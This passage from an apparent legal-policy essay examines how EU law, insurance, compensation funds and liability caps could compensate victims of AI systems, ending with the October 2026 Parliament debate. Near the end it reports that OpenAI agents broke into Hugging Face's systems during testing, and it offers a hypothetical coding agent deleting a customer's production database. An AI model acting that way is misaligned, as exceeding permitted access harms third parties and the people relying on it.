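Full liability does not solve the problem if the operator has only €250,000, because bankruptcy also caps what the operator pays. The Expert Group cites the economist Michael Faure, who observed that lawyers often see liability insurance as protection for victims, whereas economists also see it as a remedy for injurers taking too little care. If the insurer covers the full €1 million and can check the sensors, the premium that just covers expected claims is €100,000 without them and €50,000 with them. Even an operator with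 few assets will then spend the €30,000 for sensors, provided the law requires insurance to run the robot.

Premiums do not restore the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot tell careful operators from careless ones and charges them all the same. The precaution then saves the operator nothing, compared with €12,500 under the capped pool alone. If the operator must pay the first €250,000 of any claim, the precaution again saves it €12,500, but that is still too little. Premiums also fail if the law caps liability at €250,000, because the precaution then saves the insurer only €12,500 and the insurer has no reason to offer a bigger discount. A compensation fund that charges every operator the same fee does not reward care either.

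Motor insurers can use past claims to set prices. The directive entitles policyholders to a statement of their claims over at least the previous five years, and insurers that use these statements must treat those from other member states the same as domestic ones. Claims records will probably be less useful for an AI system whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months. The insurer would need to test the new model or inspect how the operator supervises it.

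### Whether insurers will sell the cover

On the day Parliament adopted its 2017 resolution, the trade association Insurance Europe objected to compulsory insurance for all robot producers, in a statement reproduced in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). Its spokesman, Nicolas Jeanmart, argued that compulsory insurance works only with sufficient claims data, a high level of standardisation and plenty of insurance capacity, and that robotics did not meet these conditions. Insurers would have to charge for their uncertainty, and the high premiums could keep new products off the market.

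Jeanmart also warned that compensation funds could lead producers to lower their safety standards, since taxpayers or other producers would share the cost. This is a fair criticism of a fund with flat contributions, but it applies equally to insurance with flat premiums. Although insurers have an obvious interest in staying free to refuse a risk, their point about the lack of data is still serious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2020), who did not share that interest, also found no data for calculating how severe the risks of advanced technologies were.

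Nine years later there is far more AI to insure, and insurers, at least in the United States, are using their freedom to refuse to cover it. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and describes how it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such a system. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code, so the exclusion might apply to a delivery robot if a language model plans its route.

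An optional form has no effect until an insurer adopts it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions and expects them to adopt the forms soon. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

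Insurers differ in how they treat AI, though. Most still do not mention it in their policies, which leaves room for disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach than a broad exclusion, which he thinks could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

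Lyons gives a good reason for the insurers' caution. One AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 10% chance of a €1 million loss in a given year, expects about 100 losses, or €100 million. If the accidents are independent, there will rarely be more than 130. If all the customers use the same model and the 10% is the chance that a shared flaw causes a loss for every one of them, the average is still €100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes €1 billion. Separate capped pools would protect insurers from that bill because victims would bear most of the losses themselves.

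In the United States, insurers are also unsure who is liable. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that develops a model and the one that uses it.

AI may still be insurable. Insurers excluded hacking and data breaches from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, and a booming market in separate cyber insurance followed. AI-specific policies already exist, but most companies have not bought one, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. It also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.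 If that is right, insurers cannot simply reuse the security checklists they use to set discounts for cyber cover, and will have to find out which precautions work for AI.

A European law modelled on compulsory motor insurance could stop insurers from relying on AI exclusions against victims, but it would not oblige them to sell the policies. For now, a duty to insure every AI system would face the problem the Expert Group described in 2019. A duty limited to physical machines in public places, with bank guarantees or deposits as an alternative to insurance, would be easier to meet.

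Developers could also insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, the companies that build the most advanced models. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Trout et al. argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this work, and that most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

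A mutual could deal with the pricing problem better than an outside insurer, because its members understand the technology and would lose their own money if they let in a careless competitor. But it would have only a few members, their models may share the same weaknesses, and each member has commercial reasons to hide its incidents from the others. A very large loss could also exhaust the mutual's capital, and victims would then need a claim against the developer that caused the loss or against the state.

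## What EU law covers after the AI Liability Directive, and what is left for a capped pool

A pool or an insurance policy is of little use to someone who cannot prove a claim. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot may not know whether the manufacturer built it badly or the operator ignored the instructions, and those two companies hold the records that would show what happened. In 2022 the Commission proposed to make such claims easier to prove, but left for later the question of who would hold the money to pay them.

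### What the 2022 proposal would have done

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered fault claims outside contract, in which the victim has to show that someone breached a duty and so caused the harm. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI. The AI Act makes companies keep records on these systems but gives victims no right to see them.

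Suppose the robot is a high-risk system, its instructions rule out busy roads, and the operator refuses to give the cyclist the route logs. The cyclist could have asked a court to order their disclosure, even before suing, by presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the operator had disobeyed such an order after the cyclist sued, the court would have presumed that the operator had breached its duty of care.

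The cyclist would still have had to connect that breach with what the robot did, which is hard when nobody can readily explain how the system reached its decision. Article 4 told courts to presume this connection on three conditions:

- the operator had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour;
- the cyclist had proved that the robot's behaviour caused the injury.

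Sending the robot onto a forbidden road would probably have met the second condition, but failing to file a form with a regulator would not have. The operator could have rebutted either presumption with evidence. For systems outside the high-risk category, the causal presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

None of the nine articles in the proposed AI Liability Directive creates a fund, caps liability or requires anyone to buy insurance. The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Consumer organisations strongly supported this, but most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission deferred both ideas to a review because, it said, the products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale. Article 5 set that review for five years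 after the deadline for member states to adopt national laws, which would have been at least seven years after the directive came into force.

### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and published the withdrawal on 6 October. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law. The Commission also said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach.

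Parliament was divided over the directive. Its internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). On 3 December 2025, the Legal Affairs Committee voted not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

The withdrawn proposal would have given victims some help with proof, but it contained no compensation pool. Fault claims remain under national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, doubts that the directive would have helped much in the hardest cases. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, she points out that the directive left the meaning of fault to national law, and that there may be no one at fault when an opaque medical AI system harms a patient.

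In a second study for Parliament, dated July 2025, Bertolini concluded that adopting the directive unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it. He argued that courts would fall back on the national rules they knew, and that the directive would stand in the way of better rules. For high-risk systems, he still prefers strict liability for a single operator, who could then recover from others in the supply chain.

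He also opposes caps. He argues that two million euros, the ceiling for injuries in Parliament's 2020 draft, could be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car crash with several victims. This is a good objection to a single figure for all AI systems, but a weaker one to a pool sized for each system. Somebody would still have to choose the size, however, and an operator who chooses its own cap will choose a low one. Parliament's own research service had been more open to caps. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, it criticised the Commission in 2024 for analysing too few options and raised strict liability combined with caps as one option.

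### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission proposed *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) in 2022 as a companion to the AI Liability Directive, and unlike that proposal, it passed. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

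Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), cited here as it stood just before signature. The recitals add that this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. As long as a manufacturer controls the software, it is also liable for defective updates and for failing to supply safety updates.

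The victim can sue the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. If there is neither, the company that handles warehousing and dispatch is liable. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name any of these within a month. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market or into service. A business that only uses the agent does not count as a manufacturer. This matters for the digital peculium because most versions are meant to protect the owner or user.

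Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain harms: death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used for work. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

For these claims, claimants still have much of the help with proof that the AI Liability Directive would have provided. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it does not comply. They must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The loss of the directive therefore most affects businesses, which cannot use the product rules, and people harmed by an operator's careless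 use of a system that had no defect.

It is uncertain how much the new rules will help claimants. Bertolini observes that few cases under the 1985 directive reached the courts and that claimants won even fewer. Manufacturers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of advanced models have reason to try this defence, because they often cannot predict what their systems will do. Member states can abolish it for particular categories of product.

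EU countries are adopting the new product liability rules at different speeds. Germany's rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive generally cannot be enforced directly against a private company, so an Austrian victim may have to wait for the national law or try to claim compensation from the state for passing it late.

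### What Article 15 rules out

Under Article 15 of the new directive, member states must ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. If a manufacturer puts €250,000 into a pool and a defect causes €1 million of injuries, the manufacturer still owes the other €750,000, even if the victim agreed to a limit or a national statute restricts payment to the pool. The new directive also drops an option in the 1985 directive that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor).

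The ban protects only the injured person, so companies can still agree among themselves who finally bears the cost, as far as national law allows. Article 12, for example, lets a robot maker that builds in software from a small firm agree to waive its right to recover from that firm. The cyclist can still sue the small firm directly if its software was defective.

Article 15 does not stop a manufacturer from setting money aside either. This could be valuable because the directive does not require manufacturers to insure. A developer can sell a risky product through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The subsidiary's liability is unlimited, but the victim can recover only what the subsidiary has, unless an importer or some other company is also liable. A compulsory pool would at least guarantee that the subsidiary had some money to compensate victims.

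Article 8(5) deals with victims who get nothing because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because nobody is liable under the directive. Member states may, but need not, use existing sectoral compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money. The article sets no minimum payment, so a state could presumably limit what its scheme pays. Such a limit would not cap anyone's liability, because the scheme pays when the victim has nobody else to collect from.

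### Five kinds of loss

A pool may secure payment of any of the claims below. Whether it may also limit them depends on the loss and on whom the victim sues.

| Loss | Manufacturer of a defective system | Operator | Can a pool cap the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury | Liable without fault | Liable under national law | Not against the manufacturer; against the operator only if national law allows it |
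| Consumers' property | Liable without fault | Liable under national law | As for injury |
| Business property | Liable under national law or a contract | Liable under national law or a contract | Yes, if a statute or valid contract term says so |
| Pure economic loss | Often liable only under a contract | Often liable only under a contract | Yes, against people who agreed to it; against strangers only by statute |
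| Contract broken by an AI agent | Usually not liable to the other party | Liable as a party to the contract | Yes, within national limits on such terms |

The Product Liability Directive leaves claims on grounds other than a defect to national law, so Article 15 does not prevent a member state from capping what an operator owes for an injury. If a properly working robot injures a cyclist because its operator sent it down the wrong road, a national cap of €250,000 would leave €750,000 of a €1 million loss uncompensated. If a defect also contributed, the cyclist could claim the full €1 million from the manufacturer, because Article 13 does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party was also at fault. National law would then decide how much the manufacturer could recover from the operator. A cap meant to encourage people to use robots could therefore shift part of the bill to manufacturers,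 who would probably raise their prices.

A company that develops a robot and runs it itself is both manufacturer and operator. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use, so a cap on operators' liability would not protect the company from claims based on a defect.

Parliament suggested a liability cap in 2017, but the new law rules it out for manufacturers when the damage is to consumers' property. If a defective robot wrecks a family car, the manufacturer owes the car's full value. Januschewsky notes that victims also no longer have to bear €500 of the loss themselves. The law does not cover damage to the defective robot itself, so its buyer has to rely on the contract of sale or on other national rules.

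If the same robot hits a van that a courier uses only for work, the directive does not cover the van, but it would if the courier also took it on family holidays. The rule for data is stricter, since any professional use excludes them. If a defective agent ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses both for work and at home, the manufacturer must pay for the laptop, but this directive does not require it to pay for the clients' pictures stored there.

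A cap is more plausible for business losses of this kind. If a coding agent deletes a customer's production database, the customer usually has a contract with the supplier and could have kept backups, bought insurance or insisted on a larger pool. National law determines whether a limit in the contract is valid, and courts in many countries will not enforce one in cases of deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. A courier who never dealt with the robot's operator has not agreed to any limit, so only a statute could impose one. The case for such a statute is weak, because the courier had no more chance to negotiate than the cyclist did.

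Claims for pure economic loss vary most from country to country. German tort law generally does not compensate such loss when it results from mere negligence, while French law has no such general rule. A stranger who loses money because an agent published false figures might therefore have a claim in one country but not in another, and a cap would be pointless where there was no claim to limit. Clients who entrust money to an agent depend mainly on their contracts. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Even a capped pool would leave these customers better off if it paid some of those losses.

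Claims for leaks of personal data need separate treatment, even when the loss is purely financial. They arise under the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles victims to full compensation and which the product directive does not affect. A national law that limited these claims to a capped pool would probably conflict with the regulation.

Contracts made through an AI agent are closest to the Roman case. Suppose a travel company's agent reserves 200 hotel rooms and the company then refuses to pay. National law determines whether the order binds the company, particularly if the agent exceeded its instructions. If the order is binding, the company owes the price. The company and the hotel could have agreed beforehand to limit claims over the agent's bookings to the money in a €50,000 escrow account, and courts would probably enforce that limit in most circumstances. If the customer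 is a consumer, EU rules on unfair contract terms make such a limit much less likely to hold. Neither of the Commission's 2022 proposals covered these claims, and businesses can set up such accounts without new EU legislation.

### The dispute of October 2026

Parliament discussed AI liability again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI rules. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called withdrawing the directive a big mistake and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

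The Commission's representative, Jozef Síkela, blamed national governments, saying the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", where those governments vote on EU laws. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. MEPs had already asked for the directive's revival in a written question, E-10-2026-003743. A week before the debate, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

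The AI Act does little to compensate victims. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate it, told the same outlet as Soares that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim anything. The Product Liability Directive does more, but only for the people and harms it covers. Van Sparrentak's point about testing concerns a gap in the directive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Businesses cannot claim under the directive. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which may well be true of a model still under test. Hugging Face would have to claim under national law or, if the break-in happened outside Europe, perhaps under foreign law.

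In Soares's and Stanciuc's accounts of the debate, no speaker proposes compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or a cap. Axel Voss, a German conservative, came closest, asking for liability requirements as part of an international inspection system for AI. He was responsible for Parliament's 2020 resolution, whose draft regulation included compulsory insurance and caps. Reviving the 2022 directive as it stood would not restore either measure. A victim who won in court against an insolvent operator would be left with an unpaid judgment.
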